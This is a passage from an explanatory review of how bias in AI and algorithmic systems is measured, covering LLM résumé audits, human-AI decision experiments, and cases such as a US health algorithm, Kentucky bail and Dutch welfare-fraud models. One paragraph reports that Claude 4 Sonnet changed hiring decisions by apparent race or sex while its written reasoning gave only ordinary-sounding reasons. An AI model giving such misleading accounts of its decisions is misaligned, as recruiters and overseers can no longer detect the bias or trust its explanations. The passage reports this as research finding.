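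Accents produce similar results in models that process speech. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which people with different accents read the same script. Google's and OpenAI's models gave lower scores to the Chinese and Nigerian readers than to the American and British ones. Unlike in Lambert's study of bilinguals, each accent came from different people, so the voices may have differed in other ways too.

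### Résumés that differ only in name

In a correspondence audit, labour economists answer real job advertisements on behalf of invented applicants. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés names common among white Americans and the other half names common among black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with black names, or about one in ten and one in 15.

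This design is strong because the employers were really hiring and did not know about the experiment. The difference in callbacks would have been an allocative harm if the applicants had been real. However, the design covers only the first stage of hiring and cannot show what the employers were thinking.

A researcher can repeat the test on a language model as often as she likes, the advantage that Kleinberg and colleagues saw in algorithms. But the test no longer involves an employer, so it measures only a difference in the model's recommendations.

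These audits differ even on which group benefits. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) had three models rank résumés by how well they matched a job description, and found that white names did better in 85% of comparisons. Other researchers asked chatbots for a decision and found much smaller differences, which they could often remove by telling the model not to discriminate.

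Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that this instruction worked only because the tests were so simple. They used real résumés from people in information technology, and every prompt included a warning against bias. Then they added the kind of detail an employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. These are their results for leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

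| What the model received | Difference in interview rates by race |
|---|---|
| Résumé and warning against bias | Close to zero |
| The same, plus details about Meta, with a yes-or-no answer | 6–9% in favour of Black candidates |
| The same, but the model reasons before answering | None measurable |
| The same, plus an instruction to accept only the top 10% | The bias returns |

Across the models and settings, the differences reached 12% and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers wondered whether Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but deleting them had little effect.

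Swapping candidates' names exposed bias that the models' explanations did not reveal. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who read it would have seen only ordinary-sounding reasons.

This experiment supports the sociotechnical view in one respect, because a model that had passed a bias test became biased when it was given a few paragraphs about its employer. However, the most successful remedy was purely technical. The researchers found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes Black from white names, and another that distinguishes women from men, and shifted each to its midpoint while the model ran. This kept the difference in interview rates below 2.5% in every setting they tried and only slightly reduced the models'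 general ability. The method required no theory of hiring, although someone had to decide that race and sex should not affect who gets an interview.

The settings were more realistic than those in simpler tests, but most had no detailed job description, and none had a recruiter. The experiment shows that a clear result in a simple test can disappear in a more realistic one, but it doesn't show which group the bias would favor at a real company.

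### Do short tests predict longer tasks?

A simple test of bias would still be useful if models that did badly on it also did badly in practice. Blodgett and colleagues had complained that researchers took this for granted. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested the assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021). They altered word embeddings to make them more or less biased, measured the bias with a standard test of word associations, and used the embeddings to build systems for detecting hate speech and for working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. Across hundreds of systems in English and Spanish, they found that no relationship between the embeddings' bias and the systems' bias held in every case.

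Kristian Lum and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about chatbots in *Bias in Language Models*. They adapted three common measures of the link between gender and occupation: how often a model avoids gendered words, how much it favours one sex, and how closely it follows stereotypes about jobs. They applied each measure to short answers, then to bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English, all of which people might really ask a chatbot to write. A model's bias in the short answers did not predict its bias in the longer ones. For writing bedtime stories, choosing the model that seemed least biased on the short test would have worked no better than choosing one at random.

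A missing correlation can have a dull explanation, which is that one or both tests are noisy. Statisticians express this as

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. With only ten models to compare, researchers would need an observed correlation of at least 0.63 to rule out chance by the usual standard. The two kinds of bias could therefore still be related even if a study fails to find a correlation. But the short test is too noisy for anyone to rely on, including a buyer, who would have the same score as the researchers.

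Later evidence suggests that how similar the tasks are matters a great deal. Natalie Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, compared the bias of Mistral, Falcon and Llama models before and after giving them instructions or examples. Bias before and after correlated at 0.94 or higher, but both measurements used the same task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. *VIBE* (2026) tested speech models for accent bias on two collections of recordings. The models ranked in a similar order on both, with a correlation of 0.76, but bias varied greatly between tasks. In the second collection, it averaged 8.25 on the paper's scale when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates.

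A bias test can therefore give repeatable results but reveal little about a different use of the same model. A practical solution is to test the model on the task it will be used for. A publisher of bedtime stories can generate a few hundred and count the characters, which takes little more work than running a benchmark.

### People deciding with a model's advice

The experiments so far test models alone. One concern behind the framing trap is that a person's final decision may differ from the model's output. Researchers can test this by giving people a model's advice and recording what they decide.

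Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) did so in *Disparate Interactions*. They asked 554 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Everyone read short descriptions, which included the defendant's race. Some people also saw a risk score from a model that Green and Chen had built without using race. To measure how far a score moved people, a researcher can calculate

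influence = (estimate with score − estimate without score) / (score − estimate without score)

An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. In an invented example, people who see no score estimate a 40% risk for both a black and a white defendant, and the model gives both 60%. People who see the score estimate 52% for the black defendant and 48% for the white one, so the influence is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The model and the people who saw no score each rated the two defendants equally, but people who saw the score rated the black defendant's risk four percentage points higher.

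Green and Chen found that when the model's score was higher than people's own estimates, people changed their estimates more if the defendant was black. When the score was lower, they changed them more if the defendant was white. People who saw the score also predicted less accurately than the model alone, and they judged both their own accuracy and the model's poorly.

The participants were not judges, and they estimated risk without having to decide whether to jail anyone. Judges have training, busy schedules and reputations to protect, so they may rely on a risk score more or less than the participants did.

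*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested how biased AI advice affects hiring choices. In the experiment, 528 people chose candidates for 16 kinds of job. In each round, a participant saw five résumés and chose three candidates. Two résumés were from white men, two were from equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and one was from someone who was not qualified. People who had no advice, or advice that favoured neither race, chose qualified white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, people followed it up to 90% of the time. They followed it about as often whether it favoured white or non-white candidates.

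This experiment is strong evidence that having a person make the final decision is not enough to guard against biased software, though employers often promise it in response to such worries. The recruiters passed on most of the model's bias even though they were unbiased on their own, and some did so while thinking its advice was poor.

However, the design made it unusually easy to follow the model's advice, because the qualified candidates were equally good and a participant lost nothing by agreeing. A manager who has to work with the person she hires may examine the candidates more closely, especially if the model recommends someone plainly worse. The participants also did not use the model for months, so they could not notice it repeatedly recommending the same kind of person. Testing participants' unconscious associations beforehand was simple and helped a little, making them 13% more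 likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

In Green and Chen's experiment, people responded unequally to a neutral score, while participants in the hiring experiment passed on a bias they did not have themselves. An auditor would miss the first problem by testing only the model and the second by testing only the people.

### When the user is the one at a disadvantage

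In all these experiments, someone uses the model to judge a defendant, a tenant or an applicant, but most people meet a chatbot as its user. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) that researchers have neglected the relationship between a chatbot and its user. In their example, two people ask for help negotiating a salary. One receives assertive tactics and the other hesitant suggestions, although neither asks the model to judge anybody.

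They propose a common method, situated interaction auditing. The researcher keeps the request the same and changes only what it reveals about the user, such as a name, a writing style, or a direct statement like "I go to church". She then compares the answers on several measures chosen in advance, including how cautious they are, what information they contain and how useful they are. A shared method matters because studies that reveal the user's identity in different ways have reached conflicting conclusions.

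Abeliuk and colleagues tried the method with Chilean names, creating 118 imaginary users whose first names and surnames suggested a sex and a social class. The users asked three models for advice in Spanish on nine subjects. The differences were small and mostly not significant. They were largest for advice about employment, where GPT-4o mini's answers to users with upper-class names were warmer (a standardised difference of 0.48) and slightly more helpful (0.26). An older Qwen model was instead warmer towards users with lower-class names. A newer Qwen model showed no significant difference in warmth or caution.

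This is thin evidence of harm. With nine subjects, three models and many measures, some differences will look significant by chance, and the researchers did not correct for this across all the comparisons. They focused on employment because the effects were largest there, which makes a chance result more likely. They describe the study as a proof of concept, and it does show that the method is workable.

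Fleisig, Smith and colleagues found clearer differences in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*. They wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers of each variety to assess the replies. Speakers of the less prestigious varieties reported more problems, including stereotyping. Their judgement is valuable because a user sometimes wants a shorter or simpler answer, and only the user can say whether it was patronising.

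*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the answers that speech models gave to people with different accents. The answers were equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, but those given to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of comparisons overall. In a separate ranking, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. If the effect is real, these users would have no reason to complain, because each received a polite answer and never saw the better one.

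### Does swapping a name isolate race?

Many of these experiments assume that the two versions differ only in race. Critics reply that no name or dialect signals only race. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, employers called back 2.2% of applicants named Aisha and 9.6% of those named Ebony, though both names signalled a black woman. Some of that difference is chance, but employers may also have been guessing at class or age.

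| What the researcher changes | What else it may signal | How researchers have tried to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Class, age, nationality | Abeliuk and colleagues combined names that suggest sex with names that suggest class |
| College | Prestige, region, subject | Karvonen and Marks chose historically Black colleges and mostly white ones of similar standing |
| Dialect | Education, region, informality | Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors |

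These checks help rule out other explanations. Appalachian English also has low prestige, but most of its speakers are white. Hofmann and colleagues concluded from the comparison that a general dislike of dialects could not explain their results, and the text with errors ruled out a general dislike of unusual spelling. Karvonen and Marks have more direct evidence. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and this preference shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal pattern for race, which they had identified from different material. They admit that a college may still signal things other than race.

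The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that an experimenter cannot change a person's race while leaving the rest of the person as it was, because being black in America partly consists of how other people treat certain names, neighbourhoods and ways of speaking. If an experimenter removes all of these to isolate race, there may be nothing left to measure.

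Abeliuk and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that because a real user's name suggests ethnicity and class at the same time, researchers should treat the result as a response to everything the name suggests. Separating these characteristics would make the experiment cleaner but less realistic. To study a single characteristic, they advise adding other kinds of evidence, such as an explicit statement of identity.

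That reply is good enough for the person affected, because a dialect speaker marked down by a hiring assistant loses the same points whether the model reacted to race or to prestige. It is less satisfactory for a court deciding whether an employer discriminated by race, or for an engineer choosing a fix. Telling a model to ignore race may do nothing if it is responding to signs of education.

Kohler-Hausmann's argument also affects how to read an experiment that does separate race from prestige, as Abdullah and Orji's aims to. Suppose such an experiment found that models penalise African American English only because of its low prestige. The dialect has low prestige largely because of who speaks it, so a developer could not use this result to clear the models of racial bias, but only someone who knew that history could see why.

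## Observation of systems in use

Observing a system in use can show its effects on real people, but many things change at once in a hospital or a benefits office, so causes are harder to separate than in an experiment. Four systems are documented well enough for outsiders to trace what happened: an American health-care algorithm, a risk score for defendants in Kentucky, and two Dutch systems for finding incorrect benefit claims. They are not a representative sample, because investigators look for systems that seem to have gone wrong and rarely examine those that work well. The cases can show how harm arises and whether a better metric would have prevented it, but not how often AI systems cause harm.

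### Sicker patients with smaller bills

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who needs one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used one widely used tool's scores, together with medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

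Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The developer trained the algorithm, which did not use race, to predict the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need. Sicker patients generally cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but getting care also requires transport, time off work and a doctor the patient trusts. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

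Suppose white patients with four chronic conditions cost $10,000 a year on average. Black patients with four conditions would then cost about $8,200, and a model that predicted both figures perfectly would give the Black patients a lower score. A Black patient would have to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. More accurate predictions would not help, because they would reproduce the difference in spending more closely.

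A standard fairness test that checked the scores against patients' bills would have missed the problem. The scores were well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar bills. At the median score, bills averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Checking the scores against illness would have revealed the problem.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways how much a better target would change who gets help.

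| How the top 3% is chosen | Black patients in that group |
|---|---|
| The commercial algorithm | 17.7% |
| Simulation with no gap in health at the cut-off | 46.5% |
| New model trained to predict total cost | 14.1% |
| New model trained to predict avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| New model trained to predict active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The figure of 46.5% measures the size of the disparity. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This required knowing each patient's race and how ill the patient turned out to be, which no hospital could know in advance. The new models better indicate what a practical repair could achieve. They all used the same kind of data, without race, and changing the target from cost to chronic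 conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

The change had a drawback for a hospital that mainly wanted to save money, because the patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the cost model. But they also had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, up from 10.5%, so which model is better depends on what the programme is for.

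Doctors corrected very little of the algorithm's bias when selecting patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random at each score level, keeping the same enrolment rates, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health. The public statement by the company that made the algorithm, that its recommendation was "just one of many data elements" used to select patients, is therefore a weak defence.

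The company was more constructive with the researchers. It repeated their analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, in a test on past data. When the paper appeared, the company and the researchers still hoped to include the change in a future version.

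A better prediction target could have prevented much of this harm. Changing the target was a technical fix that left most of the software unchanged, but choosing the new one required social knowledge. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American medicine spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, which was a reason to distrust cost as a target. The change would still not give Black patients equal care outside the programme. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

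### Kentucky's judges

Doctors in the hospital mostly followed a biased score, while in Kentucky a racial gap appeared in how judges used a score that had not changed.

Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer would call a judge, describe the case and give the defendant's risk level. The level came from a checklist, mostly about criminal history, that produced a score from 0 to 24. Scores up to 5 were "low", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 or more "high". The judge then had a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to pay to leave jail. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without payment for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

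Under the law, about 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation to waive payment, but judges had been waiving it in only 32%. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that if judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and was higher than 32% to begin with because many defendants paid. Kleinberg and colleagues' hopeful estimate for New York's jails depended on judges following the algorithm, but judges in Kentucky often didn't follow the recommendation.

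According to The Intercept (2020), more than half of the small improvement in Kentucky had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and nobody oversaw how judges used the scores. Kentucky is not unusual. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations* notes that most places treat such tools as advice, that judges frequently ignore them, and that the tools have therefore done little to reduce pretrial detention.

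Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change in the law to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. The checklist was the same before and after June 2011, and high-risk defendants never got a recommendation. Albright could therefore calculate

effect = change for low- and moderate-risk cases − change for high-risk cases

The subtraction removes the effect of factors common to all defendants, such as crowded jails. In more than 130,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, the recommendation made judges 17.5 percentage points more likely to waive payment for white defendants, but only 9.4 points more likely for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally. Afterwards, white defendants were about ten points more likely than Black defendants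 to go free without paying, and the gap remained among defendants with identical scores.

Even if every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual difference was 9.3 points, and the other six came from how judges departed from the recommendation.

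Most of the racial difference arose because judges in counties with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less, for defendants of either race, according to Albright's analysis. When she allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. For every ten-point increase in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the judge's response to the law fell by about four points. Megan Stevenson had earlier told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one. Albright's results suggest that this explains at most a small part of the difference.

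Albright's explanation starts from the fact that Kentucky elects its judges. In a simplified version of her model, a judge demands money when

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × blame for releasing

Suppose that demanding money has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, which would cause the judge 20 units of political trouble. If the defendant goes free, there is a 10% chance of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again), and voters' blame would then cause the judge 150 units of trouble. The expected trouble is 10 units from demanding money and 15 from release, so the judge demands money. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. If this cuts the trouble from blame to 80 units, the expected trouble from release falls to 8 and the defendant goes home. In a county with less forgiving voters, the trouble from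 blame might fall only to 120 units. The expected trouble from release is then 12, and a defendant with the same checklist score stays in jail unless he can pay.

The evidence is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The link between a county's racial make-up and its judges' behaviour is no longer statistically significant once Albright controls for whether the county is rural. She also had less than three months of data from before the law. The law both added the recommendation and required judges to consider the scores. She estimates that judges were already hearing the scores in about 81% of cases, so the requirement probably explains only a little of the effect.

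A bias test on the checklist would have given the same result in May and July 2011, because the checklist had not changed. A better metric would compare bail decisions for Black and white defendants with the same score, and Kentucky had the records to calculate it. That metric could have revealed a disparity, but someone would still have had to persuade elected judges to change their decisions, and the judges faced no penalty for ignoring the recommendation.

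The reform is also hard to score. Judges became more lenient towards both groups, so on the comparative account of harm the recommendation made neither group worse off on average. The law would count as a failure if only the racial gap were measured, but the overall rate of lenient bail would not show that Black defendants gained about half as much.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. Over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt and some into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned. An application had to go through several stages before it could harm a parent in this way, though people often describe the case as a scandal about an algorithm.

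In the first stage, selection, a "risk classification model" scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The privacy association IAPP reports that the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether a person had a second nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that processing second nationalities in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority should have deleted these records in 2014, but NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that it still held them for 1.4 million people in 2018.

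The model was only one of the ways people came under suspicion. According to BTW Media, the regulator also objected to a separate practice in which officials selected people for investigation by nationality. The tax authority also kept a blacklist of about a quarter of a million possible fraudsters. NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports that an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list, and that nobody was ever removed. Being on it raised a parent's risk score, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Deleting nationality from the model would therefore have left some of the same prejudice in its data.

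The second stage was a set of harsh rules. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill could lose the whole year's allowance, even if only a small part was in doubt. Families that officials classed as deliberate fraudsters could not get an ordinary repayment plan. A missing receipt could therefore leave a family having to repay thousands of euros immediately.

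Courts should have corrected this at the third stage, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the tax authority's strict approach until 2019. In Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the head of the Data Protection Authority called the court's rulings against parents discriminatory. Parents also struggled to find out what they had done wrong. Amnesty's researchers, quoted by Dutch News (2021), blamed the tax authority's secrecy for this and found that the authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model.

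An invented example helps to separate the model's contribution from other factors. Two groups each contain 1,000 parents. The model selects 100 parents from group A and 50 from group B, and officials find a paperwork fault in 60% of the selected files. Under the harsh rule, each parent with a fault must repay €10,000, while a proportionate rule would require €500.

| Invented figures | Group A repays | Group B repays | Total |
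|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, harsh rule | €600,000 | €300,000 | €900,000 |
| Model that selects 75 from each group, harsh rule | €450,000 | €450,000 | €900,000 |
| Biased model, proportionate rule | €30,000 | €15,000 | €45,000 |
| Both repairs | €22,500 | €22,500 | €45,000 |

Repairing the model equalizes the burden between the groups but does not reduce it, because the model determines who is scrutinized and the rule determines how much they then owe. Changing the rule removes 95% of the debt, but group A still owes twice as much as group B. Comparing selection rates would have detected the discrimination, which was a serious wrong in itself, but would not have shown that the rule was ruining people.

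A table like this cannot show how much of the harm came from selection, rules or appeals, because all three affected the same families at the same time. Officials who selected people by nationality themselves might also have chosen many of the same parents without a model. Two parliamentary inquiries looked well beyond the software. According to BTW Media's summary, the first concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the second blamed fraud policy that had hardened over a long period, as well as failures by government, parliament and the courts. The model probably explains a good deal about which parents suffered but much less about how badly, so a fairer model would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

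The Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator warned that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam knew this history when it began work in 2019 on Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It gave reporters its code and ran their tests on its confidential data. Two accounts resulted: Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment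 To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, then tested whether it treated groups alike. The answer depended on the measure. These are the first model's results by citizenship:

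| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |

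The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate. Northpointe and ProPublica had disagreed in a similar way over COMPAS, but Amsterdam chose its measure before using the model on anyone. It chose the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and argued that the false discovery rate was mainly about efficiency.

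This choice has a consequence that is easy to miss. The false positive share is related to the false positive rate by

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that needs no investigation

In the data behind the table, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would meet the city's definition, but it would flag 28% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. The difference would be much smaller among ordinary applicants, because far fewer of them need investigating than in the training data. If 95% of Dutch applicants and 93% of the others needed no investigation, the rates would be 15.8% and 16.1%.

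The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

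### Reweighting the past

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. Suppose investigators had found problems with 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. If each Western case with a problem counts as 1.25 cases and each one without a problem counts as 0.83, the Western group has a weighted total of 50 cases with problems and 50 without. Swapping the two weights gives the same totals for the non-Western group. A model trained on the weighted cases is less likely to associate characteristics common among non-Western applicants with wrongdoing.

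This worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share after the correction. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, but this is slightly overstated because a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together.

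### The Participation Council's objections

The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but after three meetings and six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate.

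Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. His explanation doesn't address the argument about proportion. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, added the technical objection that balancing the model by migration background would not protect women with a migration background, or those of them living in particular postal areas, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

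### The live pilot

The city went ahead with the pilot in 2023, running nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists April to July. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that needed attention.

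The bias also reversed. The first model had wrongly flagged too many men and non-Dutch applicants, but in the pilot women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. This reversal is harder to explain than the excess of flags, which Lighthouse Reports says probably arose because the city set the model's threshold too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold to reduce the number of flags.

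Part of the gap may be due to chance. If the 1,600 applicants had been half men and half women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean 80 men and 98 women. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges another weakness in the city's data. The city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it repeated parts of its own analysis.

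De Koning wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model, but the team could not say with confidence that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

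A better fairness definition would probably not have prevented Smart Check's failure. The city chose a reasonable definition and the model met it on past data, but the bias returned with new applicants. The harm was limited because the city kept measuring after launch, on a small scale, and had an official prepared to act on the result. Testing for more groups beforehand would have exposed the problem for parents, which the city never looked for. No fairness metric could have resolved the Participation Council's main objection, since a model that wrongly flags people at the same rate in every group still leads to investigations of people who have done nothing wrong.

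Bias remained after Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, because applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said her group had always called the old process discriminatory. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2025 that the city had promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists more equal treatment of almost all groups among its advantages.

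The argument has since moved to the national level. In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which advises the Dutch government, urged it to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that the commission sees a risk of structural discrimination and a threat to the rule of law. If the government agrees, it will face the same problem as Amsterdam, because officials will still have to choose whom to investigate.

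## Studies carried out with affected communities

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about a system that officials had already planned. Some researchers involve affected people earlier, to help decide what a bias test should look for or to judge a model's answers. These researchers have found harms that standard tests miss. It is harder to tell whether their tests are more valid or only apply different people's standards.

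### Focus groups on disability

For *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults. Each group first asked a chatbot for something neutral, such as a story about a disabled person completing a task, and then chose its own questions. In one of the chatbot's stories, a man in a wheelchair cannot cross the street because there is no ramp, so a little girl carries him. In another, a man with no legs becomes a successful comedian and buys himself two new legs. When participants asked about invisible disabilities, the chatbot wrote about a girl with no arms or legs.

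These stories contain no slurs or threats, so a test for toxic language would probably pass them. Participants seldom called them offensive, but objected that the chatbot presented disabled people as passive, unhappy and in need of repair, or as an inspiration to everyone else. In several stories, friends moved a disabled character without asking. One wheelchair user said strangers in grocery stores did the same to him, pushing his chair out of their way.

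In a follow-up survey, participants rated replies on questions that included whether a reply was toxic, hateful or insulting. They suggested adding 33 terms to the usual ones, including "violation of autonomy" and "stripping of identity". The usual questions therefore lack content validity for disability, because they leave out much of what matters. The new terms are not yet a measure, since Gadiraju and colleagues did not test whether two people would apply them to the same replies. All the opening requests mentioned disability, so the study cannot show how often such stories come up in ordinary use.

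### Images of South Asia

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, asked 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well to suggest subjects for four image generators and then discuss the results. Some failures were obvious to anyone who knew the subject. For Heer Ranjha, a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, one generator produced a single man dressed like a king. Pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text, although the day celebrates Bengali. Pictures of daily life in Peshawar showed a dusty street with a few rickshaws, but none of the markets, frescoes or old woodwork that one Pakistani participant had hoped to see.

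Participants noticed different problems depending on their nationality and caste. Those from Pakistan and Bangladesh complained that the generators treated India as the whole of South Asia. Indian participants made this point less forcefully. A Dalit participant, from the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, pointed out that pictures of Dalit life showed dirt and hardship but no songs or dances. She added that pictures of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed upper-caste customs. Participants from outside the oppressed castes did not describe this problem in any depth.

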